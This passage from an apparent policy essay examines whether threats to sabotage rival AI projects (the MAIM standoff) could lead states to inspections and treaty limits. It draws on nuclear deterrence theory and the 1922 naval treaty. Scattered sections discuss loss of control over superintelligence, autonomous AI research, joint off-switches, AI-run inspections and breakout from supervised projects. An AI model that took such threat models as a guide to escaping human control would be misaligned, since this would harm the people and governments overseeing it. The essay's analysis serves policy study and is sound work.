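# From deterrence to verified limits on AI: whether a standoff can lead to arms control

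## Deterrence, arms control and the claim that one leads to the other

Arms control is restraint between potential enemies on what weapons they build, where they deploy them or what they do with them. They may write this restraint into a treaty or simply practise it. The modern theory dates from about 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were acquiring the means to destroy each other within hours, and American strategists began to argue that hostile states in that position still shared military interests. From 1972 the two governments signed a series of agreements limiting their nuclear forces. Many people think these agreements grew out of the standoff.

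Since 2025, some strategists have hoped for the same sequence in artificial intelligence (AI). They expect rival states to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, and they hope the danger of this standoff will push both sides to agree to limits and inspections. Critics answer that threats of sabotage will make each side more hostile and secretive, and so delay agreement.

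### Two kinds of threat

Deterrence means keeping another state from doing something by making it expect to lose more than it gains, or to fail. A state that threatens to destroy an attacker's cities deters by punishment, since the attack might succeed but the attacker would regret it. A state that fortifies its border so heavily that no army could cross it deters by denial. Punishment depends a good deal on will, because carrying out the threat after an attack may bring the punisher nothing but more harm, while denial depends more on capability and on the other side's belief in it.

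Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers rested mainly on the threat of punishment. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), strategists wanted neither side to be able to wipe out the other's nuclear forces by striking first, so that the victim could always retaliate with more damage than an attacker would rationally accept. This condition is called mutual vulnerability. The economist Thomas Schelling, the best-known theorist of the subject, likened it to an exchange of hostages.

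The threat against AI projects is closer to denial, since its purpose is to make a bid for AI dominance fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would meet any state's bid with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Protecting nuclear missiles tends to calm a crisis, because a state whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them early. Hardening an AI project, by contrast, whether by burying it, fortifying it or tightening its security, weakens the threat that is supposed to hold the project back.

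### Why a state might fear a rival's AI

The most advanced AI systems need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which developers gather in data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a rival might find such a site alarming. If its owner built and kept control of superintelligence, AI far beyond people at nearly all intellectual tasks, it might learn to track submarines, find mobile missile launchers or shoot down incoming missiles, and so escape mutual vulnerability altogether. If the owner lost control of the superintelligence, every state would be in danger. Intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their own successors, adds to both fears because it could give others less time to react. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that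 they could be close to automating AI research.

It is an open question whether the first state to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent people in every cognitive field, could dominate the rest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that it could, but they still count preventive war, an attack now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, among the risks of a race. A government need only believe that its rival is about to win for that risk to exist.

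### What arms control is for

In the 1950s most Americans thought of military policy and disarmament as separate subjects, if not opposites. Schelling and Morton Halperin rejected this division in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve three ends: making war less likely, limiting its scope and violence if it comes, and lowering the political and economic costs of being ready for it (quoted in Egel and Vaynman, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021). They assumed that relations with an enemy involve "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Defining Arms Control*, 2009).

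The theory does not require enemies to reduce their weapons or trust each other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first printed in 1960, Schelling (2005) leaves open whether enemies should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones, and notes that the result might cost more money. Two states can share a fear of war by false alarm even if they distrust each other, and Schelling suspected that they would understand each other better if both admitted their distrust.

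His chief worry was the advantage of striking first. If two states both prefer peace but whichever attacks first will fare much better, each has to consider that the other may attack out of fear of being attacked. In a bad enough crisis, a peaceful government could rationally start the war. Arms control makes war less likely by shrinking that advantage and preventing false alarms. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be understandings about what a large data center is for, what would count as a bid for dominance, and whom to call when a system goes wrong. Kimball also raises the use of AI in nuclear command systems, where it may shorten the time left for human judgment. He wants the nuclear powers to commit to human control of any launch.

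In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, a 1991 retrospective, Jervis criticizes the early nuclear theorists for concentrating on panic in a crisis and paying less attention to the state that attacks because it sees its position steadily eroding. The second danger is the one to worry about in AI. Engineers can remove a reason to shoot first by making missiles harder to destroy, but they cannot remove a government's fear about where a rival's research will stand in two years. Better information calms that fear only if the news is good. A government that learned for certain that its rival was months from superintelligence might be more inclined to attack.

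The aim of limiting violence in war applies more easily to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing AI infrastructure far from population centers, so that a strike on it would kill fewer people. Rivals might also confine themselves to cyberattacks, or spare power grids that serve both a city and a data center. Schelling observed that limits in war hold best where they follow a clear distinction in kind, such as a border or a coastline. The distinction between cyberattacks and explosives is of this sort, although malware, unlike a bomb, can spread to other systems.

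Arms control has a poor record of saving money, even for nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk (2018) calls the savings "mostly ephemeral": Russia eventually rebuilt its nuclear forces, and the United States planned to spend more than a trillion dollars on replacing its own. The argument from cost looks even weaker for AI because chips and data centers, unlike missiles, bring in revenue and make an economy more productive. A state that limits them loses income as well as cutting expenses. The main benefit of limiting AI would probably be lower risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race involves sacrificing some safety for speed, and an agreed pace would let both sides recover some of that safety.

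A government may also agree to a limit to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as the purposes of negotiation, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. A state that leads in AI might welcome a freeze because its rival would refuse one.

### Restraint without a treaty, and how to check it

In tacit bargaining, rivals reach an understanding through their actions, without a formal agreement. Schelling set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and his essay of the same year used the example of the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing. They had signed nothing and had no right to inspect each other. Each refrained from testing because it expected that if it resumed, the other would too. Schelling thought a pause on all tests would hold better than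 a pause on selected types, because a limit that both sides must guess at has to be simple. The pause was still fragile, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

Rivals who restrain themselves by following each other's example need a limit that is both natural and visible, and AI offers none as good as "no tests". A ceiling on compute is easy to measure in principle, but any particular number is arbitrary. A ban on intelligence recursion rests on a real difference of kind, but a rival could hardly tell from outside whether people or machines were directing the research.

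Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. Satellites are the classic example. Egel and Vaynman explain that once the superpowers could photograph each other's territory from orbit in the 1970s, they could check some agreements without inspectors, using "national technical means", a state's own remote collection. Closer inspection poses a greater security risk to the inspected state, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. This transparency-security trade-off has prevented agreements that both sides wanted in principle. Schelling saw the same problem in satellites, since a camera that provides warning may later be used to pick targets.

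The security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. For example, a state may keep bombers in the air so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them on the ground, but the other side sees bombers that could already be on their way to attack. Schelling advised choosing flight patterns that visibly protected the aircraft without bringing them closer to a quick attack. Jervis links the dilemma to what he calls the spiral model, in which each side misreads the other's precautions and hostility reinforces itself.

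### The bridge from threats to limits

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these scores matters. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

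Their table leaves out sabotage. If sabotage would wreck the project of any state that raced alone, cutting the value of the attempt from 4 points to 1, restraint becomes the better choice for a state whose rival is also holding back. If the rival is racing, however, a state still does better to race, unless it is sure that its own sabotage would work. Each state therefore needs to know whether the other is racing. The bridge claim follows the same logic, with the threat of sabotage removing the temptation to race alone and inspection letting each state check on the other. The claim has four steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

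1. Both sides accept that they are vulnerable. Each concludes that it cannot shield its AI projects from sabotage at a price worth paying. The step fails if one of them thinks it can escape, and the nuclear precedent is not encouraging. Gavin finds that American leaders never fully gave up trying to escape vulnerability. After the US-Soviet limits of 1972 they spent heavily on the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, part of a build-up aimed at the Soviet Union's own forces.

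2. They want to avoid mistaken attacks. Neither gains from a strike on a data center that was doing something harmless. A government may still prefer to keep its rival guessing, since a published threshold for sabotage also tells the rival how far it can safely go. Jervis makes a related point about nuclear crises: some fear that events will run out of control keeps leaders careful, and leaders who thought confrontations quite safe would feel freer to provoke them.

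3. They exchange information. Here the transparency-security trade-off bites hardest, because the state receiving the information is the one that has threatened to attack. Fear of the enemy is not the only obstacle either. Egel and Vaynman note that early Soviet leaders also worried that openness would lead their own citizens to doubt the system.

4. They codify limits and inspections. Technical change can undo the work before anyone signs. Schelling recalls that between two conferences on a nuclear test ban, somebody discovered "decoupling", a way of muffling an underground explosion, and the ban suddenly looked harder to police. Negotiators on AI should expect such surprises often.

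Vulnerability alone does not take states through all four steps. The United States, Russia and China can all devastate one another. Yet New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Kimball wrote that September that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear matters.

Gavin has a more basic objection, that deterrence may be the wrong starting point for arms control. He argues that an implicit bargain steadied US-Soviet relations in 1963, while the United States still had an overwhelming nuclear lead. Washington undertook to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and Moscow dropped its demands on West Berlin. Relations broke down in the 1970s, after the two sides had reached a rough nuclear balance and signed limits. He does not blame the balance for that, but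 he concludes that political accommodation has to come before limits on military technology. Applied to AI, this would mean that Washington and Beijing need some understanding over disputes such as Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, before inspectors can do much good.

### The chain that runs the other way

The opposing claim is that the same threat makes arms control less likely. A state that hears its data centers described as targets will hide what it can and harden the rest. Its rival then sees less, and the fortified, heavily guarded sites it can still see look like preparation for the bid for dominance it feared. The threat also strengthens those at home who always said that the other side could not be dealt with. An official who proposes to admit foreign inspectors must explain why the country should show its most valuable sites to a government that has threatened to wreck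 them. Eventually nobody proposes inspections, and the talks end or never begin.

Schelling's own work shows how hard it can be to combine threats with reassurance. In July 1961, the year *Strategy and Arms Control* appeared, he advised President Kennedy on the crisis over West Berlin, a Western enclave that conventional forces could not defend. He wrote that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk, and that destroying the target was incidental. Gavin points out that the Soviet leadership might have taken such a signal for the start of a general war. Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official, later objected that if one side fires three weapons the other may fire six, then twelve may follow, and at some point one side will stop sending messages and attempt a first strike. The Johnson administration did try graduated force against North Vietnam, using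 conventional bombs. The bombing was meant to change Hanoi's incentives and end its support for the insurgency in the South, but it failed.

The steps in this chain can fail too. Hardening takes money and time, and a large data center is difficult to hide. Hostility at home does not always prevent a deal. Egel and Vaynman cite the 1987 missile treaty, which the superpowers negotiated amid tense relations and while the United States was accusing Moscow of breaking earlier agreements. Jervis also shows where the two approaches fit together. A threat persuades only if the state making it will act when the other crosses the line and will not act otherwise, so sabotage that continues whatever the target does gives the target no reason to stop.

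### What would count as evidence

A treaty that follows a threat is weak evidence that the threat led to it, because something else may have produced both, or the treaty may have come in spite of the threat. The claim that deterrence leads to arms control is better supported if the threatened government cited its vulnerability in its own records as its reason for talking, if the two sides began exchanging information while the threat remained, and if the limits outlasted the immediate danger. Finding the four steps in their expected order would also support it.

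Evidence for the opposing claim would include cases in which sabotage or attack drove a programme underground, led to inspectors losing access, or discredited the officials who favoured talks. It would also include agreements that came only after threats had eased. Changes of leadership are the main complication, because neither chain accounts for them. Jervis, writing as the Cold War ended, credited the sudden progress in arms control less to shifts in the balance of power than to the transformation of the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev.

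The effect of a threat also depends on what the threatened state wants. Jervis compares two wars, though he warns that neither neatly fits the model it illustrates. Threats and insecurity helped cause the war of 1914, while British conciliation helped cause the war of 1939. A government that arms out of fear may relax when its rival reassures it, but one that arms out of ambition may see the same reassurance as weakness. The same threat could therefore start talks in one case and end them in another. The best evidence of its effect is probably what the target did between the threat and the first serious offer.

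## The 2025 proposal to turn threats against AI projects into inspections

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence with keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive. But their hope for inspections depends almost entirely on MAIM, the standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

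Hendrycks and colleagues arrive at the standoff by rejecting the alternatives. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would require armed forces to forgo capabilities they badly want, such as advanced hacking. If governments signed a treaty that nobody could verify, each would suspect the others of secret work and continue its own. They call such a treaty "toothless" and expect states to break any agreement that has no threat of force behind it. They also reject a national crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because they expect rivals to act against it. They think the standoff already exists in rough form, since the largest AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. In their view, it steadies relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations", provided governments recognise the position they are in.

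A government that relies on espionage alone may sabotage the wrong data center, because one that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that answers customers' questions when seen from outside. The owner of a harmless site therefore has a reason to accept inspections that prove it is harmless, and a rival can use the threat of sabotage to demand them. When both governments are in this position, each can offer inspections of its own sites in exchange for inspections of the other's.

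### What each measure is meant to prevent

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay stable by itself. Among other measures, they want understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the 1972 limits on missile defenses.

An escalation ladder is a sequence of hostile steps in order of severity. The 2025 proposal's ladder begins with espionage and covert sabotage, continues through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers, and ends with threats against assets unrelated to AI. (An appendix states that the proposal does not advocate attacks.) The proposal calls for the AI powers to make these steps clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack on one project for the start of a general war. A ladder also gives the target several chances to stop. But covert sabotage fits this scheme badly. If engineers blame a failed training run on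 an ordinary bug, their government has received no warning. If they later discover the sabotage, they may start to suspect it behind every fault.

Building data centers far from cities would also help keep a limited attack from escalating, since an owner who has lost buildings but few people is under less pressure to retaliate. Nuclear powers put missile silos in remote areas for a similar reason. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy takes up the idea in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, and suggests that governments that favour the standoff should also keep data centers away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. A government can do this alone, without trusting anyone. But a rival who expects few casualties may be quicker to attack.

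The distinction between destabilizing and acceptable projects is meant to prevent indiscriminate sabotage. Hendrycks's standard example of a destabilizing project is an intelligence recursion run by thousands of AI systems, while a data center that runs consumer services should be safe from sabotage. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, because it determines what a state keeps if it holds back. A government that must give up only the recursion can comply and still have a thriving AI industry, so it has far more to lose by defying the threat than one that must give up advanced AI.

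Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 as a precedent for mutual observation. Under the treaty, states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding military deployments. The AI equivalent would calm fears of a secret build-up. Aircraft and satellites can find a large data center and give some idea of its size and power supply, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Delaney concludes that a government that wanted the standoff to work would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what it was doing. The government would then also have to accept a risk of theft.

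Inspections could show whether a site is creating new destabilizing models, which aircraft cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether the site complies, so that the owner can keep its code secret. Joint off-switches go further, since they would let a worried rival have a project shut down without attacking it. A false alarm would then mean losing some days of work, whereas a missile would destroy a data center and perhaps start a war. The switch would also help if the owner lost control of its own system. But a rival would have to believe that the switch worked and that the owner had no copy of the project running elsewhere, so inspections would still be necessary.

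### The end of the path

The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that the powers might eventually begin an intelligence recursion together, the same activity they had threatened to sabotage if any of them tried it alone. The powers would proceed at a moderate pace under multilateral supervision, accept little risk, and negotiate how to share the benefits.

This end state would be much harder to police than the standoff. While every recursion is forbidden, any sign of one is evidence of a violation. Once a supervised recursion has begun, inspectors have to check its speed, the compute it uses and whether anyone is copying the results to a site of their own. Each participant is also learning much of what it would need to break out, meaning to leave the project and finish alone before the others could respond.

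A promise to share the benefits reduces that temptation only if governments believe it, and by the time the benefits are to be shared, one of them may be strong enough to refuse. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. He raises the possibility of writing into the specifications of American AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

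### Why a state that feels safe would go further

Governments have little reason to seek inspections if the standoff works without treaties, and they may lack the leverage to obtain them if it works badly. In September 2025, Hendrycks answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, written with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish minimal forms of MAIM, which need no new treaties, from more stable forms, which include verification and enforcement. They hope a minimal form will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable one.

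Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states will not hurry to build verification without a strong reason, and that a deterrence regime supplies one. Wary rivals also will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Sabotage gives them a way to stop violations, so the same threat that leads states to negotiate also enforces their agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can pressure states that would otherwise refuse to cooperate.

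This reconciles what the 2025 paper says about treaties with what it says about verification, but it does less to explain why a government would move from the minimal form to the stable one. Suppose a government puts the yearly chance that a rival will wreck one of its harmless data centers by mistake at 10 percent, and the loss at $50 billion. Inspections that cut the chance to 2 percent are worth $4 billion a year to it, and it should accept them if the secrets and targeting information it gives away are worth less than that. If the standoff is calm and the chance of a mistaken attack is only 1 percent, even perfect inspections are worth no more than $500 million a year. These figures are invented, but in general a government gains less by letting inspectors in when the standoff is calmer. When the standoff becomes tense, the gain rises, but so does the danger of showing a hostile rival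 where to strike. A government with excellent spies has even less reason to agree, because inspections would tell it little new.

A better reason to go further is that the standoff may not stay safe. A commenter on Delaney's review assumed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. A training run that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about $4 million in five years, and a state could hide it at a secret site. Governments that foresaw this might set up verification while the important sites were still large and few. But the same trend would also make verification harder, so an agreement would have to take effect early or cover much smaller quantities of compute.

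A state that dislikes the standoff could also escape it by making itself invulnerable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do this by committing itself to massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its projects and concealing their progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a standoff in which the two sides have no firm understanding about thresholds and escalation. It would also be easier to defend at home, where opponents could portray negotiation under threat as giving in to blackmail. A commenter who defends MAIM beneath their essay admits that this strategy would attract a state that wanted to escape. The commenter thinks rivals could prevent some forms of escape by threat alone, for example by promising to attack a large underground data center, but that other measures to preserve vulnerability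 would need both sides to agree. So states may need to negotiate an understanding just to maintain the standoff, well before it can lead to one on inspections.

### Red lines that a rival can see

A red line is a threshold that triggers the threatened response if a state crosses it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the proposal's main weakness is that it lacks a usable red line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is. The threatening state must also be able and willing to act. The harm it threatens must outweigh the target's gain, and the target must respond to costs and benefits.

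Abecassis argues that this route to inspections is circular. A state is supposed to win transparency by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a red line, but it cannot make that threat properly without enough transparency to tell whether the line has been crossed. The only way he sees around this is to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival agrees to be more transparent. He notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail, and that any transparency they granted under this pressure would need very close checking.

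Hendrycks and Khoja offer a way out of the circle, though they do not address it directly. In their account, deterrence begins with what each state can do alone and develops into international verification. They say security at most AI companies is so lax that capable intelligence services can already get in. If that is true, a government can use espionage to make a rough threat, then use the threat to obtain better information. This works only while the companies remain easy to penetrate, and a threat of sabotage gives them a strong reason to improve their security. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues more broadly that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the 2025 paper allows. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but reply that it would be just as dangerous in a race without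 MAIM.

They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has brought down the power grid. They concede that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. But they argue that governments could begin with a loose understanding and refine it in regular talks, and that if talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show that a line had been crossed. But Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the 2018 American nuclear posture review as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage a US data center at all.

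Loose red lines are vulnerable to salami slicing, in which a state advances by steps too small to justify a response. Abecassis points out that AI research already proceeds this way, as each new model speeds up researchers a little more. He also doubts that anyone can separate the dangerous projects from the useful ones, since a model that programs better than any before it will probably be better at AI research too. He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Rivals can see a chip factory, but this line would prevent advanced AI development altogether, so a state would get much less in return for its restraint.

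Hendrycks and Khoja reply that transparency mechanisms would help states commit to an earlier red line if the recursion proved too late a point to stop. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, while Abecassis fears it could be too quick to catch. Their reply gives a reason to invest in inspections under either view, but it does not show how governments that still lack inspections would agree on the earlier line.

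### Whether the threat would hold anyone back

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr replied to the 2025 paper within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They object that giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A state that would lose its programme either way might as well pursue it. In the simple game of the previous section, the threat worked because mutual restraint was worth 3 points and a sabotaged bid only 1. If restraint is also worth only 1, the threat gives a state no reason to choose restraint.

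Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that continues despite the threats. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Threats aimed at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, might steer it towards safer ones. And if it hardened its sites and refused every request for talks, other governments would at least know that it did not intend to cooperate. These are real benefits of the standoff, but they arise when a state refuses to cooperate, so they are not evidence that the standoff leads to inspections. The better answer to RAND is that a state would be giving up only its most dangerous projects, but that depends on the separation that Abecassis doubts.

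The RAND critics also doubt that the attacks are feasible. In his later essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls their view that neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argued that a state that built superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Because nobody would know when the decisive moment had arrived, they expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoia. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that races to superintelligence create this danger even without MAIM, and that MAIM's clear escalation ladders, talks and inspections would reduce it. They reject the charge that the threat is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage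 is a form of self-defence.

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it, since engineers can go back to a saved version of a model or move to other hardware. He notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small. If real governments behaved like this, sabotage would become a routine setback in AI research that both sides could bear without offering inspections.

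Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time and easy to trace to its source. The victim's forces will probably survive it and can be relied on to get through when they retaliate, the weapons do not act by themselves, and everyone understands all this. None of these conditions holds as strongly for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja find the comparison unhelpful because MAIM works by preemption: a state disables a project it fears instead of retaliating after an attack. They say the saboteur can therefore remain anonymous, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can prove who did it. That may be right for deterrence alone, but an anonymous saboteur cannot ask for inspections, and the victim would not know whom it had to reassure.

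### A one-in-four estimate

Delaney tried to estimate probabilities for the standoff in his review. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats, though the argument would work with the roles reversed. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If such attacks occur, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war.

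0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252, or about 25 percent

He reads the result as the chance that threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. But by his definitions, the chance of a delay that long is 42 percent (0.70 × 0.60), and the final factor adds the condition that Washington gives way. He thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong, but that the Chinese government might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. He expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and suggests that Washington could present a retreat as a response to its own worries about safety.

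None of this estimates the chance of inspections. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. But whether that deal would last for years is a further question, which he says "depends crucially on verification". Without verification, each side would feel pressure to break out of the deal before the other did. If the standoff had an even chance of producing adequate verification, the chance of the whole sequence would be about one in eight. But nobody has good grounds for choosing even odds, and governments might also agree to inspections without a standoff.

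The reader who worked out the falling cost of training was more confident than Delaney about the standoff but less hopeful about where it would lead. This reader put the chance of a milder version, limited mostly to cyberattacks, at about 60 percent. They expected it to delay superintelligence by a few years at most, mainly through sabotage, with little mutual commitment to slow down. Another reader thought Delaney's 70 percent was too high, arguing that Chinese technology companies would probably stay close enough to the frontier for the country's leaders to tell themselves they were not about to be overwhelmed.

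### Rival proposals in 2026

Mazarr has since proposed replacing the threat with a policy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies and AI systems harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would offer complete dominance. If he is right, the panic that drives MAIM may never come, and neither will the leverage that is supposed to produce inspections. His policy would also make limits harder to verify, because it includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, and inspectors cannot count what a state has hidden.

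His former co-author takes a similar direction in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes making the American AI ecosystem resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting technical progress. Neither proposal requires the two powers to agree on an upper limit for AI.

Others reject limits on principle. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argued in a July 2026 paper that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. It also argued that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to catch up. The first point applies less well to MAIM's central limit, which forbids an activity rather than capping the number of systems. The point about China is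 harder to answer. Delaney's bargain requires China to slow down too, but a US government that believed it was ahead would still have to be persuaded that an equal limit was a fair exchange for its lead.

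## Bargains between a leading and a lagging power: the 1922 naval treaty and the 1946 Baruch Plan

A limit on AI would require the leading state to give up its lead, unless the limit was unequal and the lagging state formally accepted a lower one. Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have taken control of atomic energy and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The United States was the stronger party both times. The main difference was that the Soviet Union would have had to risk more than Japan did before getting anything in return.

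### Why Japan accepted three-fifths

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships to compete with one another. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, brought them to a conference in Washington in November 1921 and opened it by proposing that they stop. In February 1922 the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. EBSCO, a research database, gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the three main naval powers was therefore 5:5:3.

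The Japanese delegation had asked for a 10:7 ratio with the Americans, and Hughes offered 10:6. Baron Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, insisted in public that Japan's defence required the higher figure, but in private he worried more about having no treaty at all. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) describes a cable of 1 December 1921 in which Kato warned Tokyo that American and British pressure would probably wreck the conference, and that the building race that followed would leave Japan with less than the 60 percent it was refusing. The cable is evidence from a government's own records that its weakness was a reason to settle, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim that a standoff can lead to arms control. But Kato feared that the United States would outbuild Japan, and nobody had threatened to attack Japan's shipyards.

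In return for Japan's signature, the three governments also agreed not to add to their bases and fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would therefore have to cross the ocean without a strong base at the far end. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little by agreeing, because he expected Congress to refuse to fund such bases anyway. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a battleship that Hughes's experts had counted as unfinished, and the Americans kept two newer ships in place of two older ones.

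The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch, and fortified harbours also took years. If the United States had broken the limits, Japan would have had time to respond.

### What the codebreakers contributed

American officials read Kato's cables throughout the conference. The Black Chamber, a secret codebreaking office led by Herbert Yardley and funded by the State Department and the army, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. In the most useful one, intercepted on 28 November, Tokyo told the delegation to avoid a clash with Washington and London and to try for 10:7, then for 10:6.5. If both failed, Kato could accept 10:6, provided that Japan kept the *Mutsu* and obtained limits on Pacific fortifications. The final bargain closely resembles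 that third option.

Markle found that the decrypts mostly confirmed what Hughes already meant to do, although some popular histories credit them with his success. On 27 November, a day before the interception, Hughes had told his ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by his original proposal. The ambassador had already reported that the Japanese cabinet badly wanted an agreement and would not back Kato if he took an extreme position. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decrypts "of mixed importance", since some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had printed, but credits them with helping to move Japan to its minimum position. Both judgments can be right, since Hughes would probably have asked for 10:6 without the decrypts, but they made it easier for him to hold out for it.

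Spies would have a harder job in an AI negotiation than they had in the naval talks. Hughes needed them only to learn how far Japan would compromise, because he could count its battleships by other means. A government negotiating over AI might need spies to learn both how far its rival would compromise and what AI capabilities it had, and each success would lead the rival to guard its secrets better.

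### How the limits ended

The treaty capped battleships but not cruisers, so the powers began to compete in cruisers instead. They negotiated again in 1927 and 1930. At the 1930 talks in London, the Japanese delegation accepted a compromise, although the navy in Tokyo had demanded that it not yield. Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

Part of the trouble was visible in 1921, when the Japanese government encouraged newspapers to support 10:7 to strengthen Kato's negotiating position. It then warned him that it could not control public opinion much longer, and that nationalists and military organisations would reject 10:6. Because the ratio was public, it gave them a permanent grievance. The ratio did nothing to help those who wanted to stay within the limits, though it would be wrong to blame it for Japan's later expansion.

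A cap on AI compute could repeat the problem with cruisers. If two states limited their chips but nothing else, they would compete to improve their algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips, and satellites cannot detect them.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

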